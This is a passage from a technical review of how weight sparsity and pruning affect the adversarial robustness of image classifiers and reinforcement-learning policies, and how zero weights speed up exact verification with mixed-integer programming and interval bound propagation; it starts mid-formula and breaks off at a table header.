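average ℓ2 distance = (t/2) × w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖w‖₂

An image survives an ℓ∞ attack only if its margin exceeds ε‖w‖₁. By Markov's inequality, the share of images that survive is therefore at most the average margin divided by ε‖w‖₁.

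This is only an upper limit on accuracy, so raising it doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. The limit can also be uninformative because it exceeds 1, the highest possible accuracy. In the earlier example with three features and ε = 0.1, a classifier that makes no mistakes on clean inputs has a limit of 8.7 with the sparse weights and 8.1 with the dense ones. The exact formula for the margin under attack is a better reason to expect sparse linear classifiers to resist ℓ∞ attacks.

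For ℓ2 attacks, there is no such reason to prefer sparse weights, because the average distance is largest when w points along μ₊ − μ₋, which is usually dense.

The experimental results were consistent with this analysis. Guo and colleagues trained ten classifiers to distinguish 1s from 7s, then repeatedly deleted the smallest third of the remaining weights and retrained, up to 99.74% sparsity. Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack at ε = 0.1 tended to rise with sparsity until clean accuracy began to fall. The ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary fell slightly after the first round, from 2.010 to 2.001, as measured by DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary.

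Steunou and colleagues used the same margin formula to derive a robustness guarantee. They first applied principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces an image with a short list of weighted sums of its pixels. Sparse PCA gives many pixels zero weight in each sum. If W contains these weights and a linear classifier applies weights u to the sums, no ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can change a prediction whose margin exceeds ε‖Wᵀu‖₁. Zeros in W can lower this norm, but they can also lower the margin.

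Steunou and colleagues claim a similar benefit against ℓ2 attacks, but their definitions don't support it. Their bound depends on the most that W can stretch a vector. This factor is exactly 1 for ordinary PCA and at least 1 for sparse PCA, whose rows also have length 1. Sparsity therefore can't improve the bound, which fits the ℓ2 results of Guo and colleagues. Steunou and colleagues report that sparse PCA did better than ordinary PCA against both kinds of attack in experiments with a small nonlinear network after the projection.

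### Deep networks trained without attacks

For deep networks, Guo and colleagues base their argument on the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a function can change. Let m be the gap between the predicted class's logit and another logit, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of that gap near the input. No perturbation smaller than m/L can raise the other class's logit above the predicted class's. By this measure, pruning helps if it lowers L by a larger factor than m.

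Their theorem concerns only L. It applies a random mask to the weights, setting each one to zero independently with probability α, and shows that

average L ≤ c × (1 − η)

where c depends on the unmasked weights and η increases with α. The bound falls as the network gets sparser, but for an odd reason. In the proof, η comes from the probability that every unit in the last hidden layer is off, in which case the output no longer depends on the image at all.

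This probability is tiny in any useful network. Take hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, a mask that removes 90% of the weights, and first-layer units that are each off half the time. For a given second-layer unit, the proof's bound on the probability of being off is 0.95³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷, and all 100 units would have to be off together. The theorem is correct about the direction of the effect, but the effect is too small to explain a measurable gain.

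A simpler explanation is that zeros reduce the norms of the weight matrices, and the product of those norms also limits L. However, this reduction is smaller when the smallest weights are deleted than when random ones are. If a layer's weights follow a normal distribution, deleting a random 90% of them cuts the layer's Euclidean norm by about 68%. Deleting the smallest 90% cuts it by only 34%, and retraining can then enlarge the weights that remain.

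Guo and colleagues' experiments are more convincing than the theorem. They pruned and retrained two network designs on MNIST and two on CIFAR-10, starting from ten dense networks for each CIFAR-10 design. In all four designs, accuracy under one-step ℓ∞ attacks and the distance to ℓ2 adversarial examples increased with sparsity up to some threshold. The linear classifiers showed no such gain in ℓ2 robustness.

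At extreme sparsity the gains reversed. Guo and colleagues also tested two extremely sparse MNIST networks from earlier work by two members of the team:

| Network | Sparsity | Accuracy under one-step attack, dense → sparse | Average ℓ2 distance, dense → sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 98.21% | 0.2663 → 0.3823 | 1.3899 → 1.1058 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.07% | 0.7887 → 0.6791 | 2.7226 → 1.7383 |

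For LeNet-300-100, pruning seems to help or hurt depending on which of the two attacks is used to measure robustness. Robustness could also fall sharply while clean accuracy remained competitive.

The ℓ∞ evidence is weak by present standards because both ℓ∞ attacks take a single gradient step, one of them after a random step. Under PGD, ordinarily trained networks often have zero accuracy, as Sehwag and colleagues found for VGG16. Networks that differ in accuracy under a one-step attack may therefore all have zero accuracy under a stronger one. The ℓ2 attacks are iterative and provide better evidence, but DeepFool failed to fool the ResNets on some images. Since DeepFool has no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, these failures probably reflect a problem with the attack rather than robust networks.

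*Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026) reports that pruning after ordinary training improved robustness to adversarial perturbations. The method trains a mask that preferentially removes weights whose gradients disagree across several sources of data, so any gain may come from which weights it removes and not from how many.

### Capacity and adversarial training

A small network may fail to learn anything when its training includes attacks. *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* compared networks of different widths on MNIST. The results below are for the narrowest network, either trained from scratch or made by removing filters from a network four times as wide.

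| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.25% | 0% |
| Adversarial training from scratch | 11.35% | 11.35% |
| Adversarial training with pruning from the wider network | 96.22% | 89.41% |

The second network's accuracy of 11.35% is exactly the share of 1s in the MNIST test set, so it had almost certainly learned to predict "1" for every image. The pruned network has the same number of filters in each layer and reaches 89.41%, so a network of this size can represent a robust classifier. The paper attributes the second network's failure to insufficient capacity, but the capacity it lacks is the extra that adversarial training needs to find such a classifier.

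The pruning method is a cross between a penalty and a mask. It keeps a sparse copy z of the weights θ and a running correction u, and repeats these steps:

1. Train θ on the adversarial loss plus (ρ/2)‖θ − z + u‖₂², which pulls the weights towards the sparse copy.
2. Set z to θ + u, then zero everything except a fixed number of its largest entries or filters.
3. Add θ − z to u, which strengthens the pull wherever the two still differ.

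Unlike an ℓ1 penalty, this pull has a definite target and barely constrains the largest weights. The method preserved clean and robust accuracy best when it removed individual weights instead of whole filters or columns.

### When pruned networks beat dense ones

Wang and colleagues claim to have proved that sparsity is closely associated with robustness. Their theorem bounds L by the product of the weight matrices' norms, where the norm's exponent p must be 2 or infinity. To connect the bound with the number of nonzero weights, they set p to 0, which the theorem does not allow. Smaller weights lower the bound, but that need not improve robustness. For example, halving the weights and biases of the output layer halves both L and the gap m between logits, so m/L stays the same.

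In the experiments, dense networks were adversarially trained, pruned of between 30% and 90% of their weights or channels, and adversarially retrained. The attack was PGD with 100 steps at ε = 8/255. Only 4 of the 31 pruned networks had higher PGD accuracy than their dense counterparts on CIFAR-10, but 14 of 19 did on Tiny-ImageNet. The largest gain was for a ResNet18 with 90% of its weights deleted, which had a PGD accuracy of 17.26%, compared with 14.43% for the dense network.

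The Tiny-ImageNet result may be partly due to the second round of training that each pruned network received. Retraining the dense network for the same time would have separated the effect of pruning from that of extra training. Wang and colleagues also estimated the smallest perturbation PGD needed to cause a misclassification, and this measure conflicts with PGD accuracy. All eight pruned DenseNets on CIFAR-10 had lower PGD accuracy than the dense one, yet for seven of them the average perturbation needed was larger.

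*Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review, repeats the claim that sparsity improves robustness when combined with adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 results above mostly contradict this, though the losses were often small. For example, VGG16's accuracy under attack fell from 44.68% to 44.36% when the 90% of its weights with the smallest magnitudes across the whole network were deleted.

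Researchers also disagree about winning tickets, which are sparse subnetworks that match the full network when trained from the same starting weights. *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* reports that small networks fail under adversarial training even when they inherit the full network's starting weights. But Wang and colleagues deleted 80% of VGG16's weights and found a subnetwork that reached 45.16%, slightly above the dense network. They attribute the difference to the pruning rule, because the earlier experiments removed the same share of weights from every layer, which can leave a small layer with too few.

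Wang and colleagues' best VGG16 was dense. They trained a winning ticket, copied its weights back into the full network, reset the deleted weights to their starting values and retrained the whole network. Accuracy under PGD attack rose to about 47.5%. The sparse phase gave the dense network a better starting point. They also tried to make large networks sparse with an additional penalty and report that it failed. Rakin and colleagues, however, found gains from an ℓ1 penalty on two CIFAR-10 networks, so the benefit probably depends on the details of training.

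### Sparsity and robust overfitting

When adversarial training goes on too long, PGD accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on test images, a problem called robust overfitting. Chen and colleagues tested whether using fewer weights would reduce it, with both fixed and changing masks.

The fixed-mask method, Robust Bird, starts with ordinary training, which takes less computation than adversarial training. After each epoch, it identifies the smallest weights. When this set stops changing much from one epoch to the next, the method deletes those weights and trains the rest adversarially.

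Flying Bird uses adversarial training throughout and starts from a random mask. Every few epochs, it deletes some of the smallest remaining weights and restores an equal number of deleted ones, choosing those with the largest gradients and starting them at zero. A variant also changes the total sparsity, deleting more weights when the gap between training and test accuracy has grown in most of the recent epochs and restoring more when the validation loss has stopped changing.

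Chen and colleagues tested ResNet18 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet at ε = 8/255. The methods cut training computation by 80% to 88% and greatly reduced the gap between training and test accuracy under attack. The exact reduction is unclear because the paper gives 34.44% both as the amount by which the gap shrank and as the size of a remaining gap. Accuracy under attack on test images rose by at most 0.60%.

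The gap between training and test accuracy shrank by tens of points while test accuracy barely changed, so the sparse networks mainly did worse on the training images. They memorised less without becoming much more robust to attacks on new images. Stopping training early also reduces robust overfitting in a dense network, so the clearest advantage of sparsity here is that it saves computation.

Robust Bird's results make it less clear how much the choice of mask matters. HYDRA chooses its mask using the adversarial loss, and *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* rejects pruning before adversarial training as infeasible. Yet Robust Bird takes its mask from a network trained without adversarial examples and still reaches robustness comparable to that of a dense network. Chen and colleagues suggest that these masks lead to a flatter loss surface, which often goes with better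 generalisation. A simpler explanation may be that ResNet18 and VGG16 have plenty of spare weights, unlike the small MNIST network that failed when trained from scratch.

### Lipschitz constants and condition numbers

*Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* proposes two competing effects, which could explain why sparsity helps in one study and hurts in another. Moderate sparsity lowers the Lipschitz constant, which makes the network less sensitive to input changes. Extreme sparsity empties whole rows or columns of the weight matrices, which raises their condition number.

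The condition number κ(W) is the most that W can stretch a vector divided by the least that it can stretch a vector of the same length. For y = Wx, a change δ in the input satisfies

‖Wδ‖/‖y‖ ≤ κ(W) × ‖δ‖/‖x‖

When a weight matrix has a high condition number κ, a small relative change in its input can cause a large relative change in its output. If the matrix has a column of zeros, it maps some nonzero vectors to zero, and κ is infinite.

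The pattern fits the experiments of Guo and colleagues, but the proposed mechanism is doubtful. The central theorem is

½ × L/‖W‖ ≤ κ(W)

where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch a vector. For a single linear layer, the difference between two outputs changes by at most 2‖W‖ times the size of the perturbation, so the left side never exceeds 1. The right side is never below 1. The inequality holds for every matrix, dense or sparse, and says nothing about what pruning does.

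A network can also be robust when a layer's condition number is infinite. A layer that ignores half the pixels has an infinite condition number, but an attacker gains nothing by changing those pixels. The formula m/L explains the reversal more simply. Pruning lowers L, but a network with too few weights left can't keep the gaps m between logits large.

The method in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* does improve results. It chooses a mask by estimating how much each deletion would change the adversarial loss, then trains with an added penalty

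λ × Σ log(10⁻⁴ + ‖Wₗ‖²), summed over the layers l

where ‖Wₗ‖ is the Euclidean norm of all the weights in a layer. The paper presents this as a limit on the condition number. Its gradient, however, shrinks all the weights in a layer by the same fraction, as weight decay does, and this leaves the condition number unchanged. Any effect on κ must come from how training responds.

The results below are for WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Each entry gives accuracy under PGD / AutoAttack, in percent.

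| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 53.27 / 49.16 | 52.21 / 47.46 |
| New mask without the penalty | 55.25 / 49.92 | 51.37 / 45.61 |
| New mask with the penalty | 57.63 / 54.09 | 56.32 / 53.54 |

Under AutoAttack, the penalty improves accuracy over other sparse networks by about 4 points at 90% sparsity and 8 at 95%. These gains are large, but they don't show that sparse networks beat dense ones. The paper's evidence for that is a rise in PGD accuracy from 68.68% to 72.76% as sparsity increases from 0% to 90%. However, the table lists 57.63% for the same design at 90% sparsity, which is 15 points lower. A different form of adversarial training may explain the mismatch, but 57.63% also appears elsewhere in the paper as accuracy under a one-step attack. The comparison with the dense network needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

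### Why pruning "cannot hurt" a policy

The boldest claim comes from reinforcement learning, where training produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earn reward. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, considered an attacker who alters what the policy observes by at most ε at each step. They proved that

loss of expected reward under attack ≤ C × ε × L̃

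where C depends on the task and the type of policy, and L̃ is a product of norms of the weight matrices. Setting a weight to zero never increases any of these norms, so pruning never raises the bound.

The claim holds for the bound when all other weights are fixed, but not for the actual loss of reward. In the earlier example with hidden weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), setting the −1 to zero lowered the bound on the output's shift from 2ε to 1.5ε but, with both units on, raised the largest actual shift from ε to 1.5ε.

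Even the actual loss is an incomplete measure, because it only compares a policy's reward with and without an attack. A policy whose weights are all zero gives the same output whatever it observes, so an attacker can't make it any worse, but it is also useless. Pedley and colleagues' second bound accounts for this by adding the reward that the policy loses from pruning alone.

The first bound can also be too loose to guarantee anything. The constant C includes the factor 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward per step, where γ sets the weight of future rewards. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, this factor is about 19,800. The total discounted reward cannot exceed 100 times the largest reward per step, so the bound is informative only if its other factors are very small.

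Pedley and colleagues gradually pruned policies for simulated robots during training. The first theorem does not cover this method because the remaining weights can grow. They averaged the results over five random seeds and compared them with a dense policy trained to resist attacks. A hopping robot became more robust as sparsity rose to about 40%. A two-legged walker also improved at first, but its robustness collapsed beyond 50% sparsity. At the best sparsity for each task, reward under attack was 1.1 to 1.6 times that of the dense policy. Choosing the best sparsity after seeing the results probably inflates these figures.

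### How to test a sparse network

A fair comparison of sparse and dense networks has to account for clean accuracy, because PGD accuracy counts ordinary mistakes as failures and can fall even when a network is no easier to attack. HYDRA's VGG16 at 90% sparsity had a clean accuracy of 80.5% and a PGD accuracy of 49.5%, compared with 82.7% and 51.9% for the dense network. If attacks had broken the same share of correct answers in both, the sparse network's PGD accuracy would have been about 50.5%, so lower clean accuracy accounts for more than half of the 2.4-point loss. Training both networks to the same clean accuracy before attacking them would make the comparison fairer still.

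The two networks also need the same data and training time. Sehwag and colleagues used 500,000 extra images and reported a clean accuracy of 80.5% for that VGG16, while *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* reports 76.4% for HYDRA on the same architecture at the same sparsity. Such differences are larger than many of the disputed gains, which is a reason to use a common benchmark like the one Piras and colleagues provide with their survey.

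**Attack strength.** Testing with a single attack can overstate the robustness of two methods and also misstate the difference between them. For VGG16 at 90% sparsity, the method in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* beats HYDRA by 3.7 points under ten-step PGD but by 6.9 under AutoAttack. An image should count as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack in the set. The lowest accuracy under any one attack can still overstate robustness, because two attacks that each cause errors on half the images may do so on different halves.

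**Random variation.** Guo and colleagues trained ten networks of each design for their main pruning experiments, but many of the adversarial training results above are reported as single numbers. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 0.5 points from the choice of images alone, about as large as the best gain Chen and colleagues reported. Testing the networks being compared on the same images removes some of this error, but differences in their starting weights add further error. Researchers should therefore train each network from several seeds and choose the sparsity level on separate validation images.

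PGD fails when the gradient doesn't point towards an adversarial example, which can happen in sparse networks for several reasons. The thresholding filters in robust MNIST networks have zero gradient at dark pixels, and binarised networks can also give misleading PGD results. A large gap between logits can also cause PGD to fail. If the correct logit exceeds the next largest by 200, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is around 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in single precision, so PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing all the logits by 100 would restore the gradient without changing any prediction.

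Several results are warning signs of this failure:

- A one-step attack fools more images than PGD with many steps.
- Adversarial examples made on another network work better than direct attacks.
- An attack that doesn't use gradients beats one that does.
- Accuracy stays high when ε is very large. With pixels between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so no network can do better than always giving one answer.

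If any of these appears, the comparison is meaningless until the attack is fixed. Attacking the difference between logits avoids the rounding problem. For a step or threshold with zero slope, the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

Even a network that passes all these checks may fall to a stronger attack, which only a verifier can rule out.

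## How zero weights speed up exact verification

A complete verifier determines whether a network is robust at an image by solving linear programs, sometimes thousands of them. The total time is roughly the number of programs times the time each one takes, and zero weights can reduce both. They shorten the sums in each program, occasionally remove whole units, and narrow the bounds on the remaining units, which makes more ReLUs stable. Xiao and colleagues' measurements on MNIST roughly indicate how much each effect contributes.

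### Encoding one ReLU

Take a single unit with pre-activation ẑ and output z = max(ẑ, 0). Suppose the verifier has already established that l ≤ ẑ ≤ u, with l negative and u positive, so the unit is unstable. Tjeng and colleagues describe the unit using a variable a, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and four inequalities:

z ≥ 0

z ≥ ẑ

z ≤ ua

z ≤ ẑ − l(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force z to be 0, and the second then requires ẑ ≤ 0. The fourth becomes z ≤ ẑ − l, which holds because ẑ is at least l. If a = 1, the second and fourth force z to equal ẑ, the first requires ẑ ≥ 0, and the third holds because ẑ is at most u. The inequalities therefore allow exactly the outputs a ReLU can produce.

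The pre-activation is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a bias, which is linear. Adding the box around the image and the condition that a wrong label outscores the correct one gives a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, though stable units need no such variables.

The solver starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating a from the inequalities then leaves

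z ≤ u(ẑ − l)/(u − l)

together with z ≥ 0 and z ≥ ẑ. The point (ẑ, z) can now lie anywhere in the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), whereas a real ReLU stays on the two lower edges. This relaxed problem is an ordinary linear program, and the smallest margin it finds is never larger than the true one. If that margin is positive, the image is robust. If it isn't, and the solver has not found a real attack, the solver chooses a unit and solves the problem again with a = 0 and with a = 1. It keeps splitting in this way until it has a proof or an attack, a procedure known as branch and bound.

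A few images can account for most of the computation. For an adversarially trained MNIST network, Tjeng and colleagues' solver decided more than half of the test images without splitting, but it had to solve more than 20,000 linear programs for each of the hardest 1%.

The triangle has area −lu/2, so halving both bounds cuts it to a quarter. Narrower bounds therefore help even when a unit remains unstable, because the relaxed problem is closer to the real one and the solver needs fewer splits. Tjeng and colleagues measured this effect on an MNIST network with certified training, keeping its weights fixed. Solving took 0.08 seconds on average with bounds computed for the small box around each image, and 56 seconds with looser bounds computed for all possible images.

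### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest way to find l and u is interval bound propagation, also called interval arithmetic. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each interval as a centre c and a radius r. For the pixels, the centre is the original image and the radius is ε. A unit with incoming weights wⱼ and bias b then has

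centre = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ + b

radius = Σⱼ |wⱼ|rⱼ

The bounds are l = centre − radius and u = centre + radius. The ReLU replaces any negative bound with zero, which gives the interval for the next layer. Bounding the whole network takes about as much computation as running it twice.

In the first layer every radius rⱼ equals ε, so a unit's radius is ε‖w‖₁, exactly as far as an attacker can shift it. (If pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1, a black pixel can only get brighter, so its interval is half as wide.)

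In deeper layers the intervals are usually too wide, because the method ignores that all the units depend on the same image. Xiao and colleagues give an example with one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden units that compute x + 2 and −x + 2. The units' intervals are [2, 3] and [1, 2], so interval arithmetic puts their sum between 3 and 5, although it is always 4.

Tjeng and colleagues' verifier can also find bounds by linear programming, which takes the earlier layers into account. It runs interval arithmetic first and uses linear programming only for units that might still be unstable. In one of Xiao and colleagues' sparse MNIST networks, interval arithmetic left about 70 units of the third layer unstable per image, and the verifier's tighter bounds reduced this to 32. In the second layer, the two methods' counts of unstable units differed by only three.

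### What a zero changes in the problem

Every zero weight removes a term from the sum that defines a pre-activation. The linear program then has fewer nonzero coefficients, so the solver does less arithmetic at each step. Setting very small weights to zero can also make the calculation more stable, since solvers have numerical trouble when coefficients differ greatly in size.

Tjeng and colleagues came close to isolating this effect. In an MNIST network with certified training and one hidden layer of 500 ReLUs, they set the smallest weights to zero without retraining. They scaled up the remaining weights to keep the sum of absolute values in each layer the same, so the hidden units' intervals stayed about as wide on average. All the sparse versions also had a quarter of their output weights set to zero. The table gives the results at ε = 0.1 with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image.

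| Hidden-layer weights set to zero | Clean accuracy | Mean time | Timed out | Range for true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.82% | 312.4 s | 16.45% | 69.19–85.64% |
| 50% | 95.78% | 196.0 s | 10.65% | 74.75–85.40% |
| 80% | 95.78% | 69.7 s | 3.23% | 81.74–84.97% |
| 90% | 95.07% | 22.2 s | 0.79% | 81.24–82.03% |

The mean verification time fell by a factor of 14, and leaving out the rescaling made no appreciable difference. This suggests the shorter sums mattered more here than the width of the intervals. However, Tjeng and colleagues did not count the unstable ReLUs in the sparse versions, and some units may have become stable even though the average width did not change. The last increase in sparsity, to 90%, also went too far, since more attacks succeeded than at 80% and the network's true accuracy under attack was at most 82.03%.

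A zero weight removes a variable from one inequality, but a unit's variables z and a disappear from the whole problem only if the unit is cut off from the input or the output, or if its state is fixed. Xiao and colleagues attribute their speed-up to sparser weight matrices giving fewer variables, which is true of each inequality but not necessarily of the whole problem. If 90% of the weights are zero at random, a unit with 16 incoming weights loses all of them with probability 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. With 100 incoming weights, the probability is about 0.003%.

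Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks*, measured how many binary variables pruning removes in networks that approximate a smooth function of two inputs. These networks are not classifiers and were trained without attacks, but the solver uses the same encoding. Deleting 80% of the individual weights removed only 13% to 32% of the binary variables, depending on the network's shape and size, while deleting 60% of the units removed 56% to 61%. Deleting individual weights matched that reduction only at extreme sparsity, where deleting 99% of them removed 61% to 98% of the binary variables.

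Zeros can also stabilise units that remain connected, by narrowing their intervals. Lastruccio and colleagues proved that setting weights to zero never widens any interval computed by interval arithmetic, provided the other weights don't change. This is because deleting a weight removes a term that can't be negative from the interval's radius, a ReLU can't widen an interval, and narrower intervals in one layer give narrower ones in the next.

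The effect compounds with depth. If zeros halve the ℓ1 norm of every unit's incoming weights, the first layer's intervals shrink to half their width, the second layer's to roughly a quarter and the third's to roughly an eighth. In the deepest networks that Lastruccio and colleagues tested, with 20 hidden layers, the average interval width was around 10¹⁰ before pruning and fell by several orders of magnitude as sparsity increased. The intervals stayed narrow in these experiments even after retraining, which could have widened them again.

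Deleting weights can make a stable unit unstable, even when it narrows the unit's pre-activation interval, because it can also move the interval's centre. Suppose a unit's large weights contribute 0.1 to the centre and its small weights contribute 0.8. With a radius of 0.4, the interval is [0.5, 1.3] and the unit is always on. If deleting the small weights halves the radius, the interval becomes [−0.1, 0.3] and the unit is unstable. The theorem also covers only interval arithmetic, so the true range of an output can still grow if the deleted weight had been cancelling the effect of another.

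### A unit with a hundred small weights

Consider a first-layer unit with a pre-activation of 0.3 at the original image. It has two weights of size 1.0 and a hundred of size 0.02, and the contributions of the small weights cancel at this image. With ε = 0.1, the bounds are

‖w‖₁ = 2 × 1.0 + 100 × 0.02 = 4

radius = 0.1 × 4 = 0.4

interval = [0.3 − 0.4, 0.3 + 0.4] = [−0.1, 0.7]

The interval contains zero, so the unit is unstable. The verifier has to include a binary variable, four inequalities and a sum of 102 terms. At ẑ = 0, the relaxed problem allows an output of up to

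0.7 × 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.0875

although the real output is zero.

Setting the small weights to zero leaves the centre at 0.3 and halves the norm:

radius = 0.1 × 2 = 0.2

interval = [0.1, 0.5]

The unit is now always on, so the verifier can replace it with z = ẑ, a sum of two terms, and drop the binary variable and the triangle relaxation.

The small weights account for half of the ℓ1 norm but only 2% of the sum of squares, so an ℓ1 penalty pushes them toward zero much more strongly than a penalty on squared weights does. In Xiao and colleagues' method, the penalty itself would have to shrink these weights, because their magnitude of 0.02 is well above the cutoff of 10⁻³.

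### Adding sparsity one step at a time

Xiao and colleagues used the training recipe described earlier, starting from adversarial training on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and adding one step at a time. Build time is how long the verifier takes to find bounds and set up the problem, and solve time is how long the search that follows takes. All counts and times are averages per image.

| Training | Unstable ReLUs | Build time | Solve time | Verified accuracy | Undecided | PGD accuracy |
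|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1,517.9 | 650.93 s | 2,970.43 s | 19.00% | 77.00% | 95.04% |
| With the ℓ1 penalty | 505.3 | 79.13 s | 21.99 s | 82.17% | 13.81% | 95.25% |
| With small weights also set to zero | 502.7 | 19.30 s | 11.71 s | 89.13% | 5.80% | 95.38% |

PGD accuracy stayed near 95% throughout, so verified accuracy rose mostly because the verifier finished on more images, not because the network resisted more attacks.

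The first row covers only the first 100 test images, with a limit of 3,600 seconds each, while the others cover all 10,000 images with a limit of 120 seconds each, so it is not directly comparable with them. The 19% has a standard error of about 4 points, which is small next to the difference of 63 points. The shorter limit should also have made verification harder for the penalised network, so the time limits did not cause the rise in verified accuracy.

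The solve times are harder to compare. The averages of 2,970 and 22 seconds give a 135-fold speed-up, but they count each undecided image as if it had finished at the time limit, and the two networks had different limits. If all of the penalised network's undecided images had needed the full 3,600 seconds, its average would have been about 503 seconds. Under equal limits, the speed-up would therefore be between 6-fold and 135-fold, assuming the first 100 images are typical.

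Adding the ℓ1 penalty reduced the number of unstable ReLUs by two-thirds. It probably produced very few exact zeros, because Adam leaves weights only near zero and the cutoff was applied in the next step. The verifier still had to handle nearly all the coefficients, so little of this improvement can have come from weights being exactly zero.

Smaller weights also gave narrower intervals, which made some ReLUs stable and tightened the triangle relaxations of the rest. If all of a unit's incoming weights shrank to nearly zero, its interval narrowed around its bias, very likely making the unit stable. The penalty also changed the function the network learned, so different units may have been active. The published figures aren't enough to separate these causes.

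Tjeng and colleagues' adversarially trained network has the same design and was also trained with an ℓ1 penalty. It has 546 unstable ReLUs, close to the 505 here, which supports the link between the penalty and stability. The verifier proved 92.79% of the test images robust, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image.

Setting weights smaller than 10⁻³ in magnitude to zero reduced the number of unstable ReLUs by only 0.5%, because removing such small weights barely narrows the intervals. A unit in the fully connected layer has 1,568 inputs. Even if all its weights were just under the cutoff and every input had a radius of 0.1, removing them would reduce the radius of the unit's interval by only 0.16. This step therefore nearly isolates the effect of having fewer coefficients.

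The effect is clearest in the build time, which fell from 79 to 19 seconds. To find bounds, the verifier solves linear programs for the units that interval arithmetic leaves unstable, without searching over on and off states. The cutoff should barely have changed the number of these units, so each program must have become about four times as fast to solve.

Average solve time fell by almost half, from 22.0 seconds before the cutoff to 11.7 after it, mostly because fewer images timed out. Undecided images accounted for 16.6 seconds of the first average and 7.0 of the second. For the images the verifier did decide, the average fell only from 6.3 to 5.0 seconds, although the later figure includes harder images that had previously timed out.

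Setting weights to zero after training creates a different network, and a proof for that network doesn't carry over to the original. This doesn't matter if the sparse network replaces the original, as Xiao and colleagues intended. If the original must stay in use, a sparse copy can still help find attacks on it. Pham, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks*, using networks trained without adversarial training and 160 problems from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. They searched for attacks on the sparse copy and checked each candidate on the original.

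Searching for attacks on a copy of the network with 90% of its weights deleted and no retraining was faster than searching the original directly on 92.5% of the problems, even though the sparse copies often classified images little better than guessing. If the search finds no attack, that doesn't show whether the original network is robust.

### Reducing unstable ReLUs directly

Xiao and colleagues also tried two methods that target unstable ReLUs without aiming for zero weights. The first, ReLU pruning, replaces rarely active ReLUs with zero and almost always active ones with the identity function. This changes the network slightly but fixes those units' states for every input, so the verifier no longer needs binary variables for them.

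ReLU pruning removed 45% of the remaining unstable ReLUs, leaving 278.2 per image. Solve time fell from 11.71 to 6.43 seconds. The cutoff had reduced solve time by about the same proportion without changing the number of unstable ReLUs. Verified accuracy rose from 89.13% to 91.58%.

The second method adds a penalty called the ReLU stability loss, or RS loss, during training. For every ReLU, it adds a multiple of

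−tanh(1 + ul)

to the training loss, where l and u are the unit's bounds. The product ul is positive if both bounds have the same sign and negative if the unit is unstable. Lowering the loss therefore pushes the product up, by moving the interval away from zero or narrowing it. Counting unstable units would be a more direct measure, but gradient descent can't minimise a count, as with the ℓ0 penalty.

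The smooth RS loss only loosely approximates a count of unstable units. For the unit with a hundred small weights, the loss changes only from −0.73 to −0.78 when the unit becomes stable. A unit with bounds of −2 and 2.5 is far from stable, but it gets almost no gradient from the loss because tanh is nearly flat there. The bounds of such units probably have to narrow for other reasons, such as the ℓ1 penalty, before the RS loss has much effect.

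The bounds have to be quick to compute at every training step, so Xiao and colleagues used interval arithmetic. They improved it by tracking how the contributions of units that are always on can cancel, which gives the exact answer of 4 in their example. The improved version uses more memory and training time. Both versions overestimate how many units are unstable, so the penalty affects every unstable unit and some stable ones.

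The ReLU stability (RS) loss was tested at ε = 0.1 by adding it to a network that already had the ℓ1 penalty, the weight cutoff and ReLU pruning.

| Training | Unstable ReLUs | Build time | Solve time | Clean accuracy | Verified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse control (no RS loss) | 278.2 | 9.61 s | 6.43 s | 98.94% | 91.58% | 2.87% |
| RS loss, simple intervals | 158.3 | 4.82 s | 0.96 s | 98.53% | 94.32% | 0.22% |
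| RS loss, improved intervals | 101.0 | 4.98 s | 0.49 s | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.05% |

With the improved intervals, only 5 of the 10,000 images remained undecided, so the network's true accuracy under attack is between 94.33% and 94.38%. PGD accuracy was 95.13%, so the verifier found attacks on at least 75 images on which PGD had failed.

Solve time fell by a factor of 13, but build and solve time together fell by a factor of only 2.9, from 16.0 to 5.5 seconds, because finding bounds now took ten times as long as the search. Xiao and colleagues' headline speed-up of 4 to 13 times on MNIST refers to solve time alone. A stronger RS loss reduced solve time by a factor of 65 compared with a network trained without it, but lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point.

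### Larger perturbations and CIFAR-10

Xiao and colleagues repeated the comparison for larger perturbations and for CIFAR-10. In the last column of the table below, the lower end of each range is verified accuracy. The upper end is PGD accuracy or the share of images for which the verifier found no attack, whichever is lower.

| Setting | Training | Clean accuracy | Unstable ReLUs | Build time | Solve time | Range for true accuracy |
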